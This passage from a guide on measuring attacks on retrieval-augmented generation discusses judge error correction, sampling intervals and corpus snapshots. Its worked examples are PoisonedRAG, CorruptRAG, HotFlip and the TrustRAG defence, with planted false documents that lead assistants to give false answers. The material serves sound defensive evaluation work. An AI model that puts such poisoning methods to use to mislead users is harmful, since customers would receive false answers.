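The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and testing more questions would only make it look more certain. Something similar seems to have happened in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, judged by a fixed rule, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the responses, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

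Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for System B. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. To estimate TPR and FPR, testers compare the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of the answers, called a calibration set.

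A calibration set that mixes the two systems can widen the false gap between them. Averaged across Systems A and B, the judge's TPR is 0.83 and its FPR is 0.23. Correcting with these averages gives 38% for System A and 62% for System B, so the gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

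The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. If they differ by 0.6, as in the example, an error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate. If they differ by 0.1, it becomes an error of ten points. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about which attacks succeeded, and no correction can recover it.

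Too few human labels can make a judge's error rates hard to estimate, even when the judge is good. *ToxicRAG* compared a language model's verdicts with the majority verdict of three researchers on 100 answers from each of three question sets. On HotpotQA, the model correctly identified 73 of 75 successes but counted 5 of 25 failures as successes, a false positive rate of 20%. On Natural Questions, it counted 1 of 27 failures as a success.

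This difference hardly matters at the high success rates in that sample, where the judge counted 78 successes on HotpotQA and the researchers 75, but it matters a great deal when most attacks fail. Suppose Halden uses a judge with the HotpotQA error rates and measures an ASR of 30% after installing a defence. The corrected rate is 13%. With the error rates from Natural Questions, it would be 29%. If the judge had made three mistakes on the 25 HotpotQA failures instead of five, the corrected rate would be 21%, and with seven mistakes it would be 3%.

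The correction sometimes gives an impossible rate, such as one below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, one catalogue had only three human labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations, although people confirmed 23. When a judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's error rates are. Setting a negative rate to zero would hide the problem. Testers should get more labels or a better judge, and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in TPR and FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating this interval.

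The formula covers one attempt per question. When testers count a question as broken if any of K attempts succeeds, false positives accumulate. Suppose an attack never works and the judge has a false positive rate of 5%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, 25 attempts will produce at least one apparent success on about 72% of the questions. Real mistakes probably repeat on similar answers, which would lower that figure. A simple remedy is to have a person check at least one apparent success for every question counted as broken.

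### The judge in PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system's response contained the attacker's answer, a method called substring matching. Requiring an exact match would have been too strict, since "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" give the same answer. The team also checked answers by hand for five generators on Natural Questions.

| Generator | Black-box: substring | Black-box: human | White-box: substring | White-box: human |
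|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results. This is fair if the claim is only that the attack usually works, because even the lowest human figure is 86%. But the table doesn't support finer comparisons. By substring matching, the black-box attack did equally well against PaLM 2, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4, whereas the human figures range from 92% to 98%. Against Vicuna-7B, knowing the retriever's parameters seemed to add eight points, but by human judgement it added two. (With 100 questions per figure, sampling error alone could account for differences of a few points between generators.)

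The table gives only totals, which limit the possible TPR and FPR but don't determine them. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, people found 92 successes and 8 failures. Substring matching counted 97 successes, so it misclassified at least 5 of the 8 failures as successes, an FPR of at least 62.5%. For Vicuna-7B in the white-box setting, it misclassified at least 8 of 12 failures (67%). Substring matching looks accurate overall because there were few failures for it to misclassify.

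If substring matching missed no real successes for GPT-4, its TPR is 1 and the correction gives

(0.97 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.92

This correction reproduces the human figure because the error rates come from the same answers. For PaLM 2, which also had a substring rate of 97%, it would again give 92%, moving the rate away from the 98% that people counted. The correction also rests on only eight failures.

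Substring matching can also miss successes. Zhang and colleagues compared it with human judgement on MS-MARCO, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. It mostly counted too few successes, presumably because the generator expressed the false answer in other words. The researchers had instead worried about false positives, such as finding the target answer "no" inside "I do not know".

| Attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Substring | Language model as judge | Human |
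|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 49% | 59% | 58% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The team's own attack, CorruptRAG, beat black-box PoisonedRAG by 35 points under substring matching, 27 points when a language model judged success, and 23 points when humans did. CorruptRAG is still clearly more effective in this test, but about a third of its apparent advantage comes from the choice of judge.

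Other researchers have found better agreement. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), substring matching with GPT-3.5 as an additional check closely matched human evaluation. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) rescored a defence with a language model to allow for different wording, and the main patterns remained. But that judge, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, counted an attack as successful if the answer included the false claim. Even a judge that follows this instruction correctly can misclassify an answer that includes the claim only to reject it.

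### Mentioning a false answer without endorsing it

A customer might read, "A forum post says seven days, but our policy gives you thirty." This is a good answer, but a judge that searches for "seven days" would count it as a successful attack. Some defences can make such answers more common by getting the model to discuss contradictions between its sources.

Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of the defence TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poisoned passage for each. The attack succeeded on 60 questions without the defence and 60 with it, as measured by substring matching. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each of the same answers endorsed the false claim, and counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it.

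The total also stayed at 60 because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. With the defence, the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others. The researchers read all 40 pairs. In 16 of the first group, the defence had stopped a real endorsement. In the second group, only 6 responses endorsed the false answer, and the other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence.

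Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of defences. On Natural Questions, Dahal and Xiong compared TrustRAG with KeywordAgg, which has the model answer from passages in isolation and then combines the answers by their keywords. KeywordAgg was slightly better by substring matching, with 42 successful attacks against TrustRAG's 46, but TrustRAG was much better by endorsement, with 7 against KeywordAgg's 20. A third defence, which only told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, did harm by both measures on HotpotQA, raising the substring count from 60 to 72 and endorsements from 35 to 61.

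On HotpotQA, the endorsement judge was uncertain about 9 answers without TrustRAG and 10 with it. Even if all 10 uncertain answers with TrustRAG were endorsements and none of the 9 without it were, there would still be fewer endorsements with the defence (21) than without it (35). The researchers also labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 95 answers that had a false target, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the researchers on 64 of the other 69. Agreement is 93% if the uncertain cases are left out and 67% if they count as disagreements.

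Fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean better answers. When Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG on 200 harmless HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't classify 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The defence may have made the answers vague, or the judge may have assessed them badly. The researchers draw no conclusion about how useful the answers were.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* also requires endorsement for an attack to count as a success, and its checks on the judge were more encouraging. People agreed with 98% of 150 randomly chosen verdicts, and rerunning the judge on a sample reproduced 99.1% of its verdicts. The rerun shows only that the judge is consistent, since a judge that always mistook rejections for endorsements would also reproduce its verdicts. The 98% agreement is better evidence of accuracy, but it isn't broken down by attack or by type of error (false positives and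 missed successes).

Some answers present both the false claim and the correct answer as possibilities, without choosing between them. *PURPOSE* (2026) counts these as successful attacks, but Halden's test plan does not. *PURPOSE* criticises a rule that counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the false claim and not the correct one. It attributes this rule to Zou and colleagues, although their paper requires only that the false answer appear. Under the stricter rule, an answer that presents both possibilities counts as a failed attack. So does an answer that fully endorses the false claim, if the wording of that claim happens to include the correct answer.

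The second case is a judging error that a better judge would fix. The first is a disagreement about what should count as success, so changing the verdict changes what the ASR measures. Suppose that, of 20 answers from Halden's help desk, 5 assert that customers have seven days, 3 offer both seven and thirty, 2 mention seven days only to reject it, and 10 don't mention it. The ASR is 25% by Halden's criterion, 40% by *PURPOSE*'s and 50% by substring matching. If Halden publishes all four counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

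## Choosing queries and reporting sampling error

Halden's 35% attack success rate (ASR) comes from 20 questions, and 20 other questions from the same customers would probably have given a different rate. Even if the testers drew the 20 at random, the result is compatible with an ASR from 18% to 57% across all customers' questions. The width of that range depends mostly on the number of questions, and the way the testers chose them determines whose questions it describes.

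### What the questions represent

A query set is a sample, so the test plan should name the population it comes from, the rule for drawing it, any exclusions, the number of questions and the source of their wording. Halden might draw 150 questions at random from last year's chat log, leave out those with no definite answer, and keep each one as the customer typed it, including spelling mistakes. If the testers made up 150 questions instead, there would be no population to generalise to, so no formula could give a meaningful margin of error.

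Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on close-ended questions, which have a specific, factual answer. They drew ten at random from each dataset and repeated this ten times without reusing a question, which gave a random sample of 100 per dataset. The 97% on Natural Questions therefore estimates how often the attack works on close-ended questions in that dataset, with that retriever and generator. It doesn't cover open questions, such as which router suits a large house, and it counts every question once, however often people ask it. It is also weak evidence of how often the attack would work on questions from a company's customers, who ask about other things and phrase them differently.

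Without an attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the sampled questions on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues included the questions it got wrong in the denominator of their ASR. A tester who wants to know how often the attack replaces a correct answer with a false one would exclude them. On Natural Questions, that leaves 70 of the 100 questions. The black-box attack failed on three of the 100, so the new rate would be between 67/70 (96%) and 100%, depending on how many of those three were among the 70. On MS-MARCO, with nine failures and 83 correct answers, it would be between 89% and 100%.

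The denominator matters more when an attack works less often. Of Halden's 7 successes, 2 also occurred without the forum posts. If the clean system answers 12 of the 20 questions correctly, and the other 5 successes are among those 12, the posts spoil 5/12 (42%) of the correct answers, while 7/20 (35%) of all questions get the answer "seven days". Both figures are correct, and a report can give both if it states their denominators.

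Testing each system only on the questions it answers correctly makes systems harder to compare, because each is tested on a different set. A better model's set will usually include more of the difficult questions. If answers vary from run to run, each set will also include some questions that the system got right by luck. Clean accuracy on the selected questions is 100% by construction in the run used to select them, so testers need a new clean run as the baseline.

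Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 defence evaluations, of which 11 used exactly 100 questions per dataset. Two gave no number, and the other eight used between 33 and 12,576. At least four of the 11 used PoisonedRAG's released texts, so they probably used the same questions too. Papers that use the same questions also share the sampling error from choosing them, so agreement between these papers is weaker confirmation than it appears.

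### How wide the margin should be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar questions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve around the true rate. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. If testers repeated the test many times with newly drawn questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

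For 97 successes in 100 questions, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, although a success rate cannot exceed 100%. For 0 successes in 100, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 questions are enough to prove the attack never works.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains the true rates for which the observed count would not be surprising, and its ends are

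[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval for 97 of 100 is 91.5% to 99.0%. For 0 of 100, the upper end is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%, so a filter that stops all 100 attacks in a test might still let through one in 27. Halden's range of 18% to 57% is the Wilson interval for 7 of 20.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, written partly in reply to Miller, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow in small samples. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all true rates as equally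 likely.

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred. The two therefore differ mainly over tests of the size usual in RAG poisoning research. The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same distribution that the method assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the method generally did no worse than the central limit theorem. For a single rate, the Wilson interval is the easy choice, since it needs no starting assumption about the true rate and common statistics software includes it.

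An interval of this kind accounts only for chance variation in which questions were drawn. It doesn't account for a judge's mistakes or for questions drawn from the wrong population, and Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about such errors than about sampling variation. If Halden's help page lists 60 questions and the testers attack all 60, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty about that page, and only the variation between runs remains.

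### Comparing results on the same questions

On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded 97 times out of 100 against PaLM 2 and 92 times against GPT-3.5. The Wilson intervals overlap (91.5% to 99.0% and 85.0% to 95.9%). However, both models apparently answered the same 100 questions, since Zou and colleagues give a single retrieval score for all their generators, so comparing the intervals ignores useful information about how the results pair up by question.

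McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the outcomes differ. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The attack failed on three questions with PaLM 2 and on eight with GPT-3.5, and the published totals don't show how many of these were the same questions. That leaves four possibilities:

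| Succeeded only against PaLM 2 | Succeeded only against GPT-3.5 | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

None of these falls below 0.05, the usual threshold, so the totals are weak evidence that PaLM 2 is more vulnerable. But 0.06 and 0.23 would lead many readers to different views, and only the results for each question could show which is right. (By human judgement the counts were 98 and 87, which gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.007 whatever the overlap.)

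Miller also recommends pairing, but he subtracts one system's score from the other's on every question and computes the standard error of the differences. Pairing makes the comparison more precise when both systems tend to score high or low on the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

This calculation can give intervals that are too narrow when samples are small. If the attack succeeded against PaLM 2 alone on five questions and against GPT-3.5 alone on none, Miller's formula gives a difference of 5 points, plus or minus 4.3. That interval excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.06. Bowyer and colleagues also found that such intervals were too narrow for small paired tests, and recommend a Bayesian calculation that accounts for the pairing.

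Miller's formula is still useful for deciding how many questions to draw. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% threshold, a paired test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the per-question differences. With one run per question, V is the share of questions on which the two outcomes differ, minus δ². Suppose Halden hopes that a new filter will lower its ASR by 10 points and expects it to change the outcome on 20% of questions. Then V is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the test needs about 150 questions. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 620. A test with 100 questions will therefore often miss improvements that an operator would care about.

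### When more runs add little information

Testers can make a small query set look large by running each question several times. Suppose a team runs 40 questions five times each and reports a rate based on 200 runs. Runs of the same question tend to have the same outcome, and the within-question correlation ρ measures how strongly. It is 1 if all runs of a question always agree, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different questions. With m runs per question, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

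effective number = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, and 200 runs give about as much information as 43 independent ones. The team has done five times as many runs to gain the equivalent of three extra questions. If it treats the 200 runs as independent, its interval will be less than half as wide as it should be.

Repetition helps more when outcomes vary from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, ρ is 1/3, and running each question four times halves the variance. Even unlimited repetition could remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns against making the model's output less random to reduce the noise, because this changes the system under test and can increase the differences between questions. Halden should test at the randomness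 setting its customers use.

Kumar and Sahaym used this design to test filters, with 40 questions and five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). They don't treat the spread between seeds as a measure of precision. The retrieved documents were nearly the same for every seed, so the results would have varied little between seeds even if a different set of 40 questions would have produced quite different results.

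The 95% interval for the difference between the two filters comes from a paired cluster bootstrap. A program draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, it includes all five runs of each filter. It computes the difference between the filters on this new set and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Because the program draws whole questions, it doesn't treat five runs of one question as five independent questions.

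The sample size behind a rate can be much smaller than the number of questions. When TrustRAG screened the five highest-ranked passages for each of 100 questions, it removed 9.5% of the clean passages, with an interval from 0% to 28.6%. Almost all the retrieved passages were poisoned, so that rate is based on only about 21 clean ones.

Questions that share a source can cause the same problem as repeated runs. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied this with school mathematics problems generated from templates, where variants of a template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, from either many templates or few, and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score for the full set.

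| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals that treat problems as independent | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the score varied more than three times as much from draw to draw, but the intervals that ignored the templates stayed about as wide as before. The cluster bootstrap did much better, though it too became unreliable with few clusters. In another of Qiu's tests, all 40 programming tasks came from one software project, and the cluster bootstrap's intervals never contained the true score because resampling a single project always returns the same project. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the clustered standard errors Miller recommends were too small when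 there were few samples.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from an earlier test and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the mathematics problems drawn from 50 or fewer templates, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so the correction shouldn't be applied to any-success rates without further checks.

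If Halden's testers choose ten support pages and write ten questions about each, the last row of the table applies. If they draw 100 questions separately at random from the log, it does no harm if many concern the same page. Qiu found that ordinary intervals covered the true score 95% of the time when he drew 40 programming tasks at random from a set of 500, although all 500 came from 12 projects.

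### Sampling the wording

Customers phrase the same question in many ways, so the wording tested is also a sample. For example, rewording the PoisonedRAG questions with GPT-4 lowered the black-box ASR on Natural Questions to 87%, but that figure comes from 500 wordings of only 100 questions. Its margin of error would be about 3 points either way if the wordings behaved independently, and about 7 if all five wordings of a question always had the same outcome.

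Miller shows how much rewordings can add with a real test that asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 independent questions. That is more than 250, but a team that can do 2,500 runs would learn far more from 2,500 different questions, if it has them.

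GPT-4's rewordings also reflect GPT-4's writing style, which is probably tidier than that of real customers. An operator with a query log can group queries with the same meaning, select groups at random, and then randomly select one or two real wordings from each. Each group's chance of selection should be proportional to its size, or common and rare questions will count equally. The report should then give the number of both questions and wordings.

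### Separate rates, strata and weights

In the white-box setting, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate against Llama-2-13B was 95% on Natural Questions, 97% on HotpotQA and 74% on MS-MARCO. Pooling the 300 questions would give a rate of 89% with a Wilson interval of 85% to 92%, which contains none of the three rates. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the low MS-MARCO rate, since the interval for 74 of 100 is 65% to 82%. Retrieval doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the same attack on MS-MARCO succeeded 90% to 93% of the time against the other seven generators. Something about this model with these questions made the attack fail more often, and readers couldn't tell that from the 89% alone.

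Bowyer and colleagues give a statistical reason for reporting a separate rate and interval for each question set. Questions from different sets are not drawn from one population, so combining them into a total of 300 doesn't justify the narrow margin of error of a 300-question sample.

An overall rate still makes sense if its weights have a meaning. Suppose customers' questions at Halden are 20% about returns, 50% about setup and 30% about firmware, and attacks succeed on 60%, 10% and 20% of them. The simple average is 30%, but the share of customers' questions that would get a false answer is

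0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 23%

To estimate such a rate, testers can stratify, which means fixing in advance how many questions they draw from each group. They can draw in proportion to the groups' sizes or draw the same number from each. With 150 questions in total, both plans give Halden's weighted rate a margin of about 6 points either way. Equal numbers are better here because they give the returns group 50 questions instead of 30, which makes the estimate of that group's own rate more precise.

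Stratifying also prevents the mix of questions from changing between tests. In one experiment on competition mathematics, Qiu drew each set of problems from only 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time, compared with 99% when he kept the mix fixed.

The wrong weights can bias a rate no matter how many questions it is based on. When Qiu gave each software project the same chance of selection regardless of its size, the average score was 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting the results by difficulty removed most of the error. At Halden, a team that took equal numbers of questions from each group and forgot to weight them would report 30% instead of 23%.

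### Attackers who choose the weakest question

PoisonedRAG's threat model lets the attacker choose any target question, and an attacker who can choose will prefer one on which the attack works over one drawn at random. On this view, an average success rate of 23% understates the risk, because what matters is the rate for the most vulnerable question, which might be close to 100%.

This objection is serious where attackers can try out questions first, as they can on a public help desk. A random sample is also a poor way to rule out vulnerable questions. If Halden's log contains 2,000 different questions and the attack fails on a random sample of 100, the upper limit of 3.7% still allows for about 74 vulnerable questions. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,800 failed attacks and no successes, which is more questions than the log contains. They would do better to search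 for vulnerable questions, starting with those on which the corpus has little genuine evidence to compete with a poisoned document.

The success rate of the most vulnerable question is hard to measure. Suppose 20 questions each have a 35% chance of success per run, and testers run each one ten times. There is an 86% chance that at least one question will succeed six or more times and look much more vulnerable than the others. The highest observed success rate also tends to rise with the number of questions tried, so the highest rate among 200 questions isn't comparable to the highest among 20. Testers should therefore rerun the question that appears most vulnerable and report only the new runs, along with how many questions they tried.

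The average also remains relevant to some attackers. PoisonedRAG's attacker can't query the system, and so has little way to find out which question is most vulnerable. Other attackers care only about certain questions. A fraudster who wants customers to call a false refund number gains nothing from a vulnerable question about firmware. If the attacker's interest in a question is unrelated to how vulnerable it is, the average for the relevant group of questions is a fair estimate of the attacker's chances. The average is also better for comparing two filters, because a filter can protect most questions while leaving the weakest one just as vulnerable.

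Halden should report both the measured rate and the search result, and label the search result separately as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. For a few questions where a false answer would be very costly, such as where to send a payment, the testers can test every one instead of sampling.

The table below shows how Halden might report a complete test, with invented figures. The testers drew 50 questions at random from each group in the log, after excluding questions with no definite answer. They kept the customers' wording and ran each question once without an attack, once with it, and once with both the attack and a new filter. For every question on which the attack had succeeded, they repeated the attack ten more times without the filter, then another ten times for the weakest question in each group. The intervals for single groups are Wilson intervals, and those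 for the weighted rates use the central limit theorem. The filter lowers the weighted ASR by 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 13 calculated by the same method as for the weighted rates.

| | Returns | Setup | Firmware | All, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible questions in the log | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Questions tested | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Correct answers without an attack | 44 | 46 | 38 | 86% |
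| Successful attacks | 30 | 5 | 10 | |
| ASR (95% interval) | 60% (46–72%) | 10% (4–21%) | 20% (11–33%) | 23% (17–29%) |
| ASR where the clean answer was correct | 27 of 44 (61%) | 5 of 46 (11%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 24% |
| ASR with the filter (95% interval) | 36% (24–50%) | 8% (3–19%) | 14% (7–26%) | 15% (10–21%) |
| Questions where only the unfiltered attack succeeded | 14 | 2 | 4 | |
| Questions where only the filtered attack succeeded | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
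| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.38 | |
| Harmless chunks the filter blocked | 4% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Weakest question found: successes in ten new runs | 9 | 4 | 6 | |

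## Freezing the document collection

Halden's documents change every day as customers post on the forum, closed tickets enter the corpus, and staff revise the returns policy. If a test in September finds a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the one in March, the system may have become harder to attack, or the corpus may contain more genuine pages about returns. To tell these apart, testers need a corpus snapshot, which is a fixed, identifiable copy of the corpus and index as they stood during a test.

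### Reproducing and replicating a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results an independent group has confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines two kinds of confirmation. A group reproduces a result when it gets the same result with the authors' artifacts, such as their code and data. It replicates a result when it gets the same result with artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two words in May 2020, so "replicated" on an older badge means "reproduced" today.

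A consultant who reruns Halden's 150 questions on the March snapshot, with the same forum posts, is trying to reproduce the result, while one who writes new posts and draws new questions is trying to replicate it. A rerun can expose a mistake in the original calculation, but it repeats every weakness of the materials. If all the poisoned posts open with the customer's question, a filter that looks for the question will do just as well the second time. New materials can remove that problem, but they make a different result harder to explain because many more things could have caused it.

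Both definitions require the new measurement to agree with the old one "with stated precision". Many published success rates have no margin of error, so it is unclear how close a rerun's result has to be.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) faced this difficulty in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, when they reran an attack by Zhong and colleagues. The attack starts with a random passage from the corpus and uses HotFlip, which needs the retriever's parameters, to replace one token at a time until the passage's embedding is close to those of many questions. It succeeds on a question if at least one planted passage reaches the top 20, so its success rate corresponds to r and does not involve a generator. When Zou and colleagues ran the same attack for comparison, its texts made up 99% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions but produced the false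 answer for only 1% of the questions.

Li and colleagues ran the original code against five retrievers. These are the success rates with 50 planted passages:

| Retriever | Natural Questions: original | Natural Questions: rerun | MS-MARCO: original | MS-MARCO: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9% | 96.0% | 34.9% | 95.3% |
| DPR-nq | 18.8% | 7.0% | 13.9% | 4.7% |
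| DPR-mul | 28.3% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 25.6% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The rerun reproduced the general pattern, with Contriever the easiest to attack, DPR-nq among the hardest, and the rates for ANCE barely changed. But it gave a higher rate for Contriever-ms in all six combinations of question set and number of planted passages. The largest relative difference came with a single planted passage on Natural Questions, where the original rate was 0.5% and the rerun averaged 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typo, and the original team had not answered their email. One typo can't explain all six differences, though. The two teams may have used different versions of the retriever.

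The rerun used five random seeds for 1 and 10 passages but only one run for 50, because each passage took about four hours on a graphics processor. The single-run rates on MS-MARCO all correspond to whole numbers out of 43 (41/43 is 95.3%, for example), so they probably come from 43 test questions, although the paper lists 6,980 for that dataset. With so few questions, chance could explain the gap between 7 and 11 successes for DPR-mul, but not the gap between 15 and 41 for Contriever-ms.

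### What a snapshot has to identify

A complete snapshot of a poisoning test identifies:

- the source documents, each with its version and the date of collection
- the cleaning rules, including how the software removed duplicates
- the chunking rules, and any later shortening of the text
- the exact version of the embedding model
- the index settings
- the inserted texts, exactly as they entered the index
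- the results the retriever returned for each question.

Even small details such as duplicate removal can affect whether a poisoned document is retrieved. If five copies of a correct page fill the top five results, a poisoned document with a slightly lower score is left out. Removing four of those copies opens four places, and the poisoned document can take one. In ClimbMix, a web corpus of about 553 million documents, an estimated 39.6% of documents have a duplicate, according to an analysis cited in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026).

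Shortening retrieved documents can also affect the results. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search many times before answering, gave the model only the first 512 tokens of each retrieved document, although the documents averaged 5,179 words. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut the answer out of every document that contained it. A false claim after the first 512 tokens of a poisoned document would also never reach the model, even if the retriever ranked that document first.

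The name of the embedding model is not enough to identify it. A paper that names only "Contriever" could mean the original model or Contriever-ms, which is Contriever after further training on MS-MARCO. When Li and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Contriever, at least one reached the top 20 for 99.2% of the Natural Questions queries. With the same passages on Contriever-ms, the rate was 0.0%. Labels in code can also mislead. Irankhah and colleagues point out that parts of their code are labelled as two other retrieval methods but run BM25 on reworded queries.

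The inserted texts are easy to get wrong because software often changes them before indexing. For example, PoisonedRAG's released file lacks the question that its code adds to the texts. TrustRAG's paper describes texts without the question as its default, but Kumar and Sahaym found no such option in the released attack code. They could check another defence, RAGOrigin, because its texts were published, and all 500 poisoned texts contained the question.

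Saving the retrieved results lets another team check the rest of the snapshot. If the team rebuilds the index and gets the same ranked lists, any small differences in its setup probably don't matter. If the lists differ, the first question with a mismatch is a good place to start looking for the cause.

### Hashes and manifests

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length, and changing a single comma in the file changes the code completely. Two teams can therefore check that they have the same file by comparing hashes, without sending each other the file.

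A manifest is a list of everything in the snapshot, with a hash for each item. Part of Halden's might look like this:

| Item | Version | Collected | Chunks | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | 14 | 3 March | 2 | 9f2c |
| Forum post 20881 | Original | 3 March | 1 | 41ab |
| Poisoned post 7 | Inserted by testers | 4 March | 1 | c803 |

The manifest also lists the model files, the settings and the finished index. Halden can then hash the manifest to get a single code for the whole snapshot.

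Halden should hash each document twice, once as collected and once after cleaning. If another team's original files match but its cleaned texts don't, the cleaning software behaved differently. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which may be as trivial as an extra space. Hashes can't restore a lost document, so somebody still has to keep the files.

### Why one corpus can give different search results

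Even with identical documents, a retriever may not return the same chunks every time. Exact search scores the question against every chunk, which is slow for a large corpus, so many systems use approximate search and score only the chunks that look promising. One common method groups similar chunks into clusters in advance, then searches only the clusters nearest to the question.

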